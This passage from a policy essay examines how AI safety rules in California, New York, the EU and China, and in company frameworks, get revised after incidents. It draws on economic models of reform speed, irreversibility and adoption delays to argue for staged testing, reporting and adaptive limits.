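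None of this binds developers yet. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, writes that Californian bills usually take effect the January after they pass, unless two thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent. A bill passed in 2027 would therefore normally apply from January 2028, about seventeen months after the hack. This delay between the first sign of a problem and companies obeying a changed rule is called the feedback lag.

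More frequent reviews would shorten the lag less than one might expect. If reviews take place every T months and problems arise at random times, a problem waits T/2 months on average for the next review. If changing the rule then takes L months, the average lag is

T/2 + L

If a rule is reviewed yearly and the legislature takes a year to change it, the average lag between new evidence and a revised rule is 18 months. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends that public institutions review their AI governance every three or six months. Quarterly reviews would cut the lag only to 13.5 months, because the legislature would still need its year. If an agency could change the rule in three months, the lag would fall to 9 months even with yearly reviews.

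California considered giving its Attorney General this kind of power. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to a California Assembly analysis. A later Assembly analysis says that by September 2025 the bill provided only for advice to the legislature. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened the bill, though this does not show that they asked for this change. The power would not have fixed the definition of an incident either.

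*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a first step meant to generate evidence for later policy. The report accepts that California must make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. The hack led to proposals for a better law within four months, which is quick for a legislature, but the evidence came from a voluntary disclosure. If OpenAI had kept quiet and the investigators had missed the connection, it is unclear whether SB 53 would have required anyone to tell the state.

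### New York's RAISE Act

New York revised its frontier AI law before any company had to obey it. Legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after they agreed to amend it. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she thought the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the amended law as narrower and less punitive. The amendments may have improved the law by clarifying duties and bringing it closer to California's, but nobody had yet seen how the original worked in practice.

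*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, reports that the final act uses California's thresholds and a very similar definition of an incident. New York thus adopted the condition that a loss of control must injure someone to count as an incident, four months before the Hugging Face hack exposed the problem with that condition. States can learn from one another's experiments only if they wait for the results, but New York copied California's law less than three months after it took effect.

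New York's law, however, should be easier to correct. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can issue regulations, including ones that add reporting duties, so it could probably require companies to report escapes that injure nobody, without legislators having to change the act. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days. From January 2028, the office must also publish a yearly summary of incidents, with any recommendations for changing the act. None of this has been tried yet, because the law does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

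### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act requires the AI Office to encourage revisions to the code as appropriate, especially as technical standards emerge, but sets no date for them.

The drafting shows how quickly such a text can change. Independent experts wrote three public drafts and a final version in about eight months, with comments from hundreds of companies, researchers and campaign groups. The third draft made it optional rather than mandatory for companies to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, despite objections from civil-society groups. The final code requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control;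 and harmful manipulation. If an agency can revise a code without a vote in parliament, it can weaken the code as well as strengthen it.

The code also requires signatories to reassess their own safety frameworks at least every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate. They must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of any update within five business days, whereas California lets developers leave trade secrets and security details out of the version they publish. The code calls for an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether or not anyone is injured. That rule would suit the Hugging Face hack better than SB 53 does, except that the AI Act generally exempts testing before release.

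### China's narrow rules

China has regulated AI through a series of narrow rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China (its internet regulator) and other agencies issued rules on recommendation algorithms (in effect from March 2022), deepfakes and other synthetic content (January 2023), generative AI (August 2023), and labelling AI-generated content (September 2025). The government put a general AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it off the plan for 2025. Each set of rules builds on earlier ones; for example, the register of algorithms created in 2022 now includes chatbots.

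ChatGPT appeared six weeks before the synthetic-content rules took effect. Those rules already covered generated text, but the regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models took effect almost three years after that release.

The Chinese rules also became looser between the draft and the final version. The draft would have required companies to ensure that their training data was accurate and to retrain a model within three months if it produced forbidden content. The final rules require companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy, drop the three-month limit and exempt systems that companies do not offer to the public. Chinese companies and academics had warned that the draft would hold back the industry. The final rules are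 called "interim" but have no expiry date.

China is therefore good evidence that a government can regulate in steps and add new rules quickly, but weaker evidence that such a government learns about safety. Much of what the rules restrict is political speech, and the regulator seldom publishes the evidence behind a change, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a new rule corrects an earlier mistake or reflects a new priority.

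### Company safety frameworks

Developers revise their own rules fastest, because they need nobody's permission. Their safety frameworks typically name dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and state what the company will do if a model acquires them. These frameworks were voluntary until SB 53 required large developers to publish and follow them.

Some revisions have made the frameworks stricter. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tracks. Earlier that year, OpenAI had removed persuasion, a closely related risk, from its list. OpenAI also said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

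Anthropic's 2023 policy promised to pause training if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 it dropped the unconditional promise, arguing that the world might be no safer if one careful company stopped while others continued. The new policy added regular public reports on risk. Anthropic's argument may well be right, but a promise offers limited assurance if the company can rewrite it once it becomes hard to keep. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute warns that many frontier developers are quietly walking back their safety commitments.

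The frameworks can still affect what companies do. Less than a month after details of the Hugging Face hack came out, OpenAI said its unreleased Astra model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work on the model until the company had stronger security (Fortune, 2026). This worked as a prepared rule should, since the threshold predated the model. But OpenAI itself had set the threshold, run the tests and decided how much work to pause.

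### Pressure and uncertainty

Rules in these cases tended to loosen before they took effect and tighten after a public incident. SB 53 lost the Attorney General's power while it was still a bill, New York narrowed its act before the start date, China relaxed its draft, and the AI Omnibus postponed duties that had not yet taken effect. Only California's proposals of November 2026 followed evidence about a law already in effect, and they would make that law stricter. These few cases cannot establish a general pattern, but a plausible reason for one is that companies can estimate a rule's cost before it applies, while the people it might protect do not yet have a particular injury to point to.

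Frequent revision can also make companies put off complying. Suppose a developer wants to hire an outside auditor in early 2027. California's criteria for approving verification organisations are due in May 2027, and its registry of AI auditors starts in 2029. The developer could pay for an audit and later find that the auditor does not qualify. Federal policy adds to the uncertainty. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that an executive order of December 2025 directs agencies to challenge state AI laws. Uncertainty matters less for reporting duties. A company that has to send an incident report in three days instead of fifteen must work faster but does not have to rebuild its product.

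In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends mandatory disclosure as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. But disclosure alone does not stop a company from lowering its standards just as its models become more dangerous. Under SB 53, a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes a justification, and the law gives the state no power to reject the new version.

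### Reasons, auditors and floors

When a company publishes its reasons for weakening its framework, journalists, investors and employees can at least see the change, compare the versions and ask what evidence led to it. This pressure works best on companies that care about their reputation. A justification such as "our competitors do less" may also satisfy the law without showing that the change is safe.

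Independent outside auditors can check whether the evidence supports the change. Californian law does not yet require any developer to hire one. SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, only sets up a voluntary scheme for approving verification organisations. An auditor's independence depends heavily on who pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. An AI audit involves more judgement than a pollution reading, so it would be harder to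 recheck, but a state could assign and pay AI auditors in the same way.

A minimum standard that companies cannot lower would give more protection than either. American water law is one model. Permits to discharge waste into rivers last no more than five years, and since 1987 a renewed permit generally may not set weaker limits than the old one. The law allows exceptions, including for some new information that would have justified a different limit at the start. If the regulator is late in renewing a permit, the old one can stay in force as long as its holder applied on time, so protection does not lapse during the delay.

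A similar rule for AI would let a developer change its methods freely but require new evidence before it lowered a safeguard. California's November proposals would supply the baseline. Choosing that baseline is difficult because engineers do not agree on how to measure whether a model is under control, although they know how to measure a pollutant in a river. If legislators chose a poor measure and then forbade anyone to relax it, companies could spend years meeting a standard that protects nobody. The rule would therefore have to allow new evidence to change the measure too, as Bommasani and colleagues recommended for thresholds. Someone other than the developer would have to decide whether the evidence was good enough.

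## Whether safety rules must arrive as a package

A rule that forbids developers from lowering a safeguard needs an agreed measure of safety, an independent judge of new evidence and a regulator that can enforce the result. Any one of these may achieve little without the others. Planners cite this complementarity as a reason to pass safety rules as a package, and economists have worked out when that reason is sufficient. They studied industrialisation first and later the former Communist countries, whose governments had to decide whether to free prices, sell state firms and open their borders to trade all at once or over many years.

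### The big push as a model

Sachs's aid plan rested on the idea of a big push. In *Industrialization and the Big Push* (1989), the economists Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny showed how a country might need one even when each investment looks bad on its own. Their model country has many industries, each making a different product, and people divide their spending evenly among them. Each craft worker makes one unit a day. Factory workers make more, but a factory also needs staff who produce nothing directly, and it must pay higher wages to draw people away from craft work.

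In an invented example, each industry has 100 craft workers, who each earn 1 a day and make one unit a day that sells for 1. A factory needs 20 overhead staff, its other workers make two units each, and it pays everyone 1.5. If only one industry builds a factory, it can still sell only 100 units, because the rest of the country is no richer. It needs 70 workers, 20 for overhead and 50 for production, who cost 105, so it loses 5 a day. If every industry builds a factory, each has 80 workers left after overhead to make 160 units. Wages of 150 and profits of 10 then give people the 160 they need to buy everything each factory makes. No owner wants to build first, even though they would all gain if they built together.

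A trial of one factory would show a loss of 5, but it would be wrong to conclude that factories are unprofitable. The trap exists only because each owner decides alone. A legislature can escape it at home by passing two complementary rules in one vote. Governments deciding separately whether to regulate the same companies are in a position more like the owners'. Everyone in the model also knows that factories work, while nobody can be sure that a new AI rule will.

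### A first step that can be undone

Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, modelled a government that does not know how its reforms will turn out. As Merlevede and Schoors (2005) summarise the model in *On the speed of economic reform*, the government can introduce two complementary reforms together or one at a time. Having only one is harmful, so a government that was sure of the outcome would introduce both at once or neither. An unsure government may do better to start with one, learn from it, and reverse it if necessary before introducing the other. But if reversal causes no losses, it should still introduce both at once, because it can then learn from the whole package and still undo it. Introducing them one at a time is better when reversal would cause large losses and there is a real chance of needing it.

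The following example is invented. A government is considering a duty on developers to have new models tested, together with a power to block the release of models that fail. If the tests measure the right things, the package is worth 10. If they do not, the government blocks safe models, lets dangerous ones through and eventually has to dismantle the scheme, at a total loss of 12. If p is the probability that the design is good, the package is worth on average

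10p − 12(1 − p) = 22p − 12

The government could instead begin with the testing duty alone. That costs 2, because companies pay for tests whose results nobody can enforce, but it shows whether the tests are any good. If they are, the government adds the blocking power and gains 9, slightly less than before because of the delay. If they are not, it drops the duty at a cost of 1. The gradual path is therefore worth

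−2 + 9p − 1(1 − p) = 10p − 3

The package and the gradual path are equally good when p is 0.75. The package is the best option above that, the gradual path is best between 0.3 and 0.75, and below 0.3 the government should do neither. At p = 0.5, the package is worth −1 and the gradual path is worth 2, so starting a reform gradually can be worthwhile even when passing it all at once is not.

The comparison depends heavily on the loss of 12 from a bad package. If that loss were only 4, perhaps because the government could repeal the package within weeks, the package would be the better choice whenever either option was worth taking.

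The first step must also teach the government something. If it reveals nothing and the government goes ahead anyway, the government has paid for the trial and lost time, and a bad design will still cost it 12. The first step is then pure delay and cost. A partly reliable trial falls somewhere in between. Suppose p is 0.5 and the trial gives the right verdict with probability q. The gradual path is then worth

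−2 + 0.5[9q − (1 − q)] + 0.5[−q − 12(1 − q)] = 10.5q − 8.5

This is positive only if the trial is right at least 81 percent of the time. Most of the sandboxes researchers have studied were not designed to assess safety at all, let alone that reliably.

No legislator can calculate p for an AI law, because so few exist. Erbas (2002), in *Primer on Reforms in a Second-Best Ambiguous Environment*, calls this ambiguity and argues that it may be better to defer some reforms until the odds are clearer, as long as waiting does no more harm than reversing a mistake. In the example, a legislator only has to judge whether p is above or below 0.75. The AI Act's timetable failed before the largest part of the Act began to apply, and SB 53's definition of an incident failed its first serious test. Both faults can be repaired, but they are reasons to doubt that a new design has a 75 percent chance of being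 right.

### Reversals and speed after communism

Merlevede and Schoors tested this reasoning on 25 former Communist countries, using an index of reform that runs from 1 for central planning to 4.3 for a market economy. Their estimates imply that a one-point rise in the index reduced a country's growth by about 12 percentage points that year and added about 3 points in each later year, although the first-year figure is imprecise. Reversing reforms reduced growth more in countries that had reformed further. A one-point fall from a score of 3 reduced that year's growth by about 12 percentage points, compared with about 4 points for the same fall from a score of 2.

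They then simulated an average country under two strategies. A fast reformer finished in four years and a slow one in about nine. The fast reformer's output overtook the slow one's after about four years if there was no reversal, but a reversal in the third year kept the fast reformer behind for the whole period. A government that cared about total output during the transition should have chosen slow reform once it put the risk of reversal at 22 to 31 percent, depending on the timing and on how much it discounted the future. For a government that cared only about output at the end, the threshold was 41 to 52 percent.

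Twelve of the 25 countries suffered a reversal, but that doesn't settle the case for gradual reform, because Merlevede and Schoors counted any fall in the index, however small, and the index consists of expert ratings. Their simulation also sent both the fast and the gradual reformer back to the same score of 2, so the fast one always had further to fall, which is a large part of why fast reform looks dangerous.

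Hellman (1998), in *Winners Take All*, found that large reversals were rare. Voters removed reform governments in six of the countries that had reformed the most, including Poland and Hungary. By the end of 1994, the World Bank's ratings of economic liberalization had fallen in only two of the six, each time from 0.9 to 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 1. Hellman covers fewer years than Merlevede and Schoors and uses a different index, so both findings can be true if most reversals were small.

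Countries that stopped reforming halfway lost the most output. In 1994 the most advanced reformers produced 83 percent of their 1989 output, and the slowest produced 72 percent. The two groups in between produced 65 and 57 percent. The advanced group included several countries that bordered Western Europe and had traded with it before, so the reforms may not fully explain its better result.

Partial reform may also cause trouble. *The Transition to a Market Economy* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1992) examines reforms like the Soviet Union's after 1988, which let producers sell to private firms at any price but to state firms only at the official one. Suppose the official price of a tonne of steel is 10, a private workshop will pay 11, and the steel is worth 20 to a state tractor factory. The steel goes to the workshop because the factory isn't allowed to offer more than 10. A partial AI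 rule could divert activity in a similar way. If a government required tests only for models that companies release, a developer could avoid testing its most dangerous model by using it only internally.

Cross-country studies of reform and growth give some support to packages. *Exploring Policy Complementarities in Transition Economies*, an OECD working paper on 30 countries between 1989 and 2012, associates more complementary reforms with faster growth for up to two years. In its analysis of Kazakhstan, partial reform reduced welfare, while full reform of a selected group of related policies raised growth. These findings support small, coherent packages more than changing everything at once.

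Findings in the wider literature are more mixed. Babetskii and Campos (2007), in *Does Reform Work?*, reviewed 43 studies and found that a third of the estimated effects on growth were positive, a third negative and a third not statistically significant. Babecký and Havránek (2013) later combined 60 studies and concluded that a typical reform reduced growth at first but strongly increased it in the long run. Timing matters for AI rules too, because an evaluation in the first year would mostly record the drawbacks. But reformers in the former Communist countries knew roughly what a working market economy looked like, whereas AI regulators have no such model to copy, so learning along the way is more valuable to them.

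### Who supports the next step

Dewatripont and Roland also expected gradual reform to have a political advantage, because a modest first step is easier to start and a government can choose one whose beneficiaries will support the next. They thought companies might invest more under gradual reform too, because they would gain less by waiting to see how the reform turned out. A developer might build a testing laboratory to meet a small duty that it expected to last, but hold back if it thought a sweeping law would soon be repealed.

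Hellman found that the people who gained most from the first reforms often opposed further ones, which would have ended their profits, though they did not want communism back. They included managers who had become owners and stripped their firms of assets, bankers who profited from distorted financial markets, and local officials who kept competitors out of their regions.

Gradual reform can lose the support of ordinary voters too, even when it is going well. In 2006 Slovakia's economy was growing by 6.3 percent and unemployment had almost halved in four years, yet the reformist prime minister, Mikuláš Dzurinda, lost the election. Willems (2012), in *Essays on optimal experimentation*, offers an explanation developed with Sweder van Wijnbergen. Suppose 100 voters know that a reform will benefit 68 of them and harm the other 32 by the same amount, but nobody knows who will gain. Each voter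 has a 68 percent chance of gaining, so everyone is in favour. The reform then reaches the first 40 people, and all of them gain. The remaining 60 must include all 32 losers, so each now has a 53 percent chance of losing. They turn against the reform and outvote the 40 who have benefited.

China reformed region by region, and Willems argues that this approach can avoid this problem under some conditions. Each region has its own losers from reform, so success in one region need not suggest that all the losers live elsewhere. An AI regulator could apply the same idea by first imposing a testing duty on a random sample of the companies that the duty will eventually cover. If the regulator started with the companies most certain to pass, the others might reasonably expect to fail and so lobby against the next stage.

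Hellman's early winners probably have a counterpart in AI. A testing duty on its own would create an industry of auditors chosen and paid by the developers they examine, and those auditors would have good reason to oppose a later rule that assigned them at random. It would be easier to assign them at random from the start. But careful developers may want further rules, since these would bind competitors who spend less on safety. OpenAI's request for a tougher law in California fits that pattern, though OpenAI made it after an embarrassing incident and may have had other motives.

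### Rules that need each other

Incident reporting and an agency able to read the reports each make the other more useful. If nobody reads the reports, companies still do the paperwork, but no official notices when three of them describe the same fault. Without required reports, even an agency with skilled staff has to rely on what companies volunteer. The two do not have to start on the same day, because an analyst hired six months late can still read the backlog, although any warning in it will have gone unheeded until then. The greater risk is that the analysts are never hired, so legislators should fund them in the same law that requires the reports.

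The authority to block a model's release depends on testing more than testing depends on that authority. A regulator that can block a release but has no tests must guess, and a court might well overturn its decision. Tests are useful even without that power, because a developer may fix the faults they reveal and customers may avoid a model that did badly. In 2023 Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute to test models, but did not give it power to stop their release. Testing is therefore the natural first step, and starting there also shows whether the tests measure anything worth enforcing. The weakness of testing alone is that the most reckless developer is the least likely to act on a bad result voluntarily.

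A legislature can pass both rules now but delay the blocking power until independent testers have shown that the tests predict how models behave in use. Such a prepared rule would keep much of the option value of a gradual path, and developers who dislike the second step would have to win a vote to stop it, when otherwise they would only have to prevent one. The European Union did something simpler with general-purpose models, whose providers had duties for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Either arrangement can still fail if legislators change their minds, as the EU's did over the dates for high-risk systems.

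The parts of the AI Act that depend most on one another are those of its certification system. The maker of a medical device needs a certifier, and the certifier needs a national authority. Where that authority is missing, there is little point in starting the certification duty early as an experiment, because companies could not comply.

Other rules can work almost on their own, such as the ban on scraping faces from the internet and the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine. Whistleblower protection is more useful when a capable agency can investigate the disclosures, but courts can protect an employee from dismissal even without such an agency. Legislators gain little by delaying such rules until a larger package is ready.

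Whether one country's rules depend on its neighbours' varies with the harm. A French rule on hiring tools applies to whatever software French employers use, so it protects applicants in France even if Switzerland has no such rule. If the software's maker sells the corrected version everywhere, Swiss applicants benefit too. A Swiss rule would then add less, so the two countries' rules are partly substitutes.

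Rules against help with weapons are closer to Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny's factories. If one country makes its developers remove a model's ability to guide a novice through making a nerve agent, its citizens gain little while an equally capable model without that safeguard is available in another country. Its developers bear the burden and may lose customers, so each government has a reason to wait for the others. A single country can still usefully go first with testing and reporting, which burden developers less than restrictions do and give other governments evidence they can use. Acting together matters most for restrictions on what a model may do, because a legislature cannot enact the matching restrictions in other countries.

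## How speed and irreversibility change the value of waiting for feedback

A government that starts with testing and reporting and leaves restrictions for later is counting on the evidence to arrive before most of the harm. How well this works depends on how quickly the technology spreads compared with how quickly the government responds, and on how much of the damage people can undo.

### The feedback lag

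The feedback lag has four stages: someone detects the problem, someone diagnoses its cause, legislators or officials change the rule, and companies comply.

Which stage causes the longest delay depends on the harm. After the Hugging Face hack, detection and diagnosis took days, while rule-making and the wait for a start date make up nearly all of the seventeen months before a new Californian law would normally apply. If a hiring tool marks down applicants with a regional accent, detection may take longest, because no rejected applicant can see the pattern.

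Suppose the number of people exposed to a harm doubles every d months. A lag of T months then multiplies exposure by

2^(T/d)

Take eight months as an illustrative doubling time. The AI Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, long enough for exposure to double. The AI Act took about 40 months, or five doublings, which multiply exposure by 32. Other doubling times give very different answers:

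| Delay | Doubling every 4 months | Every 8 months | Every 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Omnibus, proposal to force (8 months) | 4 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| California, hack to likely start of a new law (17 months) | 19 times | 4.4 times | 2.1 times |
| AI Act, proposal to force (40 months) | 1,024 times | 32 times | 5.7 times |

The two European rows cover only rule-making, so the full lags were longer. But exposure can't keep doubling forever. A tool that half of employers already use can double its reach only once more, so the formula fits a product's early spread better than its later years.

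If monthly harm is proportional to exposure, and exposure doubles every eight months, a 40-month delay allows 31 times as much total harm as an eight-month delay, although it is only five times as long.

Preparation helps most when rule-making is the longest stage. Suppose detection takes three months, diagnosis one, rule-making 40 and compliance four. If exposure doubles every eight months, it grows to 64 times its original size over those 48 months. If an agency already has the power it needs and can use it within days, the lag falls to about eight months and exposure only doubles. Saving a month on detection helps as much as saving a month on legislation, but more time can usually be saved on legislation.

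Speed therefore counts against slow law-making, whether comprehensive or incremental. A government that prefers small steps gains little if each step needs its own statute, because it faces the full legislative delay every time. Even the Omnibus's one new ban, on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images, did not bind companies until more than eight months after both the Council and the Parliament had added it. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* dates the Council's position to 13 March 2026 and the Parliament's vote to 26 March. Companies did not have to comply until 2 December.

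Fast change is also a reason to keep the prepared rule simple. By the time a detailed technical requirement applies, the products it describes may no longer be sold, but a power to suspend a product that is causing serious injury should still be useful. An agency that can use such a power within days may act on a false alarm. Easy appeals and short suspensions would limit the damage.

### Two kinds of waiting

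"Waiting for evidence" can mean that the government delays a rule or that a company delays a product. Both preserve option value, because the government can still choose a better rule and the company can still decide never to sell the product. Delaying a rule also spares companies compliance costs they could never recover.

Delaying a decision is more valuable when a mistake would be harder to undo. An agency can relax a limit on reposting next month, so it loses little by setting the limit early. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its files, so a long delay to gather more evidence before release may be worthwhile. Economists have recently tried to work out how long such delays should be, and they disagree mainly about where the evidence comes from.

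### When faster growth calls for slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy of many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to have harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, the sectors that can switch back to the old technology do so, but some cannot. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to stop using chatbots even after learning that chatbots harm students.

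An imaginary planner decides for the whole of society which sectors may use the new technology. The planner cares only about average outcomes and has no added aversion to risk. It learns just by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, whether many sectors use the technology or none.

The answer is a damage threshold, L. The planner lets a sector use the new technology if the damage a disaster would do there is below L, where

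(L − α) / (ρ − gₙ) = (α − z) / (μλη) − z / (ρ − gₒ)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Output of the new technology per unit of its quality | 1 |
| z | Quality of the old technology divided by that of the new | 0.8 |
| ρ | Yearly rate at which the planner discounts the future | 0.05 |
| gₒ | Yearly growth in the old technology's quality | 0.01 |
| gₙ | Yearly growth in the new technology's quality | 0.03 or 0.04 |
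| μ | Current belief that there will ever be a disaster | 0.1 |
| λ | Yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if there will be one | 0.1 |
| η | Chance that a sector using the new technology cannot switch back | 0.5 |

The values are invented. Damage is measured per unit of the new technology's quality, so a damage of 1.4 means that a stuck sector does harm each year worth 1.4 times its output.

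With these values, a sector that switches gains 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 a year. The yearly chance that a disaster arrives and leaves the sector stuck is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005. Switching is worthwhile as long as the loss from being stuck is less than 0.2 / 0.005 = 40. A stuck sector permanently loses the old technology's output, which is worth 0.8 / (0.05 − 0.01) = 20. Switching is therefore worthwhile if the damage, minus the value of what the new technology still produces, is less than the remaining 20.

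If the new technology grows by 3 percent a year, so does the net damage, and a stream of damage that starts at L − 1 has a present value of (L − 1) / (0.05 − 0.03). Setting this equal to 20 gives a threshold of 1.4. If the technology grows by 4 percent, the divisor falls to 0.01 and the threshold to 1.2. Suppose damages are spread evenly across sectors from 1 to 5, the range Acemoglu and Lensman use. The planner would then allow the technology in 10 percent of sectors if it grows by 3 percent a year, and in 5 percent of sectors if it grows by 4 percent.

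Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons to delay adopting a technology when it improves faster, even though it then offers more. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so the potential damage grows faster as well. And when future benefits are growing quickly, the benefits lost in a short delay are small by comparison.

The result holds only for sectors where a disaster would do more harm than the technology does good. Where the damage is smaller than the output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Even with large damages, faster growth can speed up adoption for a while, because the new technology's advantage over the old one grows more quickly, which makes switching more rewarding. The two thresholds in my example compare technologies of the same current quality, so they leave out this effect.

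Acemoglu and Lensman also roughly estimate how long full adoption would take. They assume a 20 percent chance of a disaster, arriving after 20 years on average, and a 50 percent chance that a sector is stuck. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent. They chose the 20 percent by doubling a survey estimate of existential risk from AI, to allow for lesser disasters. They stress that the true values are hugely uncertain, so the finding that faster growth lengthens the path to full adoption deserves more weight than the number of years.

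The threshold in this model depends heavily on irreversibility. In the example with 3 percent growth, cutting the chance of being stuck from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the threshold from 1.4 to 2.2. Raising that chance to 0.8 lowers the threshold to 1.1, and if every sector would be stuck, the planner allows no adoption. A long feedback lag probably increases the chance of being stuck, since firms lay off the staff who knew the old method and build other systems on top of the new one. A government that requires hospitals or banks to keep a working fallback can therefore let them adopt AI sooner.

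In this model, companies left to themselves adopt too early because each counts only the damage it would bear itself. Suppose a disaster in one sector would do damage of 3, of which the company would bear 1.2. Because 1.2 is below the threshold of 1.4, the company adopts, although waiting would be better for society. A tax equal to the expected damage it ignores would be 45 percent of its output and would stop it from adopting. As years pass without a disaster, the right tax eventually falls to zero, but only if λ is greater than gₙ, which roughly means that society learns about the danger faster than the technology improves.

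Setting such a tax for every sector would take more knowledge than any regulator has. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a cruder rule that temporarily bars only the most dangerous sectors from using the technology. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although it involves no supervised testing, and they see their results as supporting the AI Act's risk-based approach. The rule still requires legislators to know in advance which sectors are dangerous.

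### When people learn from use

The case for delay depends on whether people can learn about a technology's harms without using it. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), the economist Joshua Gans uses the term "lab learning" for Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people learn about harms simply as time passes. He contrasts it with learning by doing, where people discover a harm only by using the technology. Laboratory tests can find a product's direct effects, but they are less likely to show how students change their study habits once everyone has a chatbot, or how a new recommendation algorithm changes what people post.

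Gans's model has two periods. In the first, a planner decides how much of the economy uses AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out equals the share of the economy that uses it, so the planner learns nothing if no one uses AI and is certain to learn whether it is harmful if everyone does.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, a harmful AI also does damage of 3, and the planner thinks there is a 35 percent chance that it is harmful. Using it everywhere has an average value of 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05 in the first period, so a planner who could learn nothing would refuse. But suppose the planner can learn whether AI is safe only by using it. If adoption is reversible, the planner can use AI everywhere in the first period and withdraw it if it turns out to be harmful. The second period is then worth 0.65 on average, and the total is 0.60.

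Now suppose nobody can reverse adoption. Using AI everywhere at once is worth −0.10, because there is a 35 percent chance of being stuck with a loss of 2 in the second period. Never using it is worth 0. Starting with half the economy is worth 0.10, which is better than either. The expected loss in the first period is 0.025. There is a 17.5 percent chance that the harm shows up and half the economy is stuck with it, which subtracts another 0.175 from the expected value. Otherwise the planner extends AI to everyone, which adds 0.65 for the chance that it is safe and subtracts 0.35 for the chance that it is harmful and nobody has noticed.

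The effect of learning on early adoption thus depends on what the planner would have done without it. In this table, from Gans, an optimist is a planner who would adopt AI even without learning more:

| How people learn | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | An optimist adopts more slowly, a pessimist faster |
| In the lab, as time passes | No change | An optimist adopts more slowly, a pessimist does not change |

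Gans needs an experiment covering half the economy because he ties the chance of discovery directly to the share of use, but a small, well-designed test can often reveal much more than this assumption implies. If using AI in 1 percent of the economy gave an even chance of revealing the harm, the value in the irreversible example would rise from 0.10 to about 0.30, since almost nobody would be stuck when a test went badly. In his commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans himself recommends small experiments that find harms while people can still limit the damage.

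In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) describe a policy in which a regulator either allows a product's release or first requires a trial with a limited number of users. After the trial, the regulator decides whether the company may release the product widely or must withdraw it. They argue that a tax cannot replace this decision because developers tend to be more optimistic about risk than the public, and a regulator cannot observe how optimistic each developer is. A company that is sure its product is harmless will barely react to a tax on harm. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of a voluntary trial.

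Companies have already sold chatbots to hundreds of millions of people, so some learning by doing has happened whether regulators wanted it or not. But if no agency collects incident reports or compares users with non-users, society takes the risk that Gans describes without getting the information that justified it.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

People learn about most technologies in both ways. A week-long trial of an AI tutor with a million pupils would reveal rude answers and technical faults, but not whether pupils learn less, which wouldn't be known until the end-of-year exams. A year-long trial with ten thousand pupils would reveal much more about learning, and if the tutor turned out to be bad, at most ten thousand pupils would have lost a year.

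*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns both from the scale its technology reaches and from the passage of time. At each date, the company decides how far to scale up, and it can never scale back down. It knows at least as much as the regulator, but it cares less than society about the harm or gains more than society if things go well. The regulator does not know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants.

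The recommended rule is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology itself, given what it knows by then, and forbids the company to go further. Below the limit, the company may do as it likes without tax or penalty. For the tutor, the limit might be 10,000 pupils until the first exam results. The regulator might then raise it to 100,000 if the results are good, but would keep it at 10,000 if they are bad or unclear.

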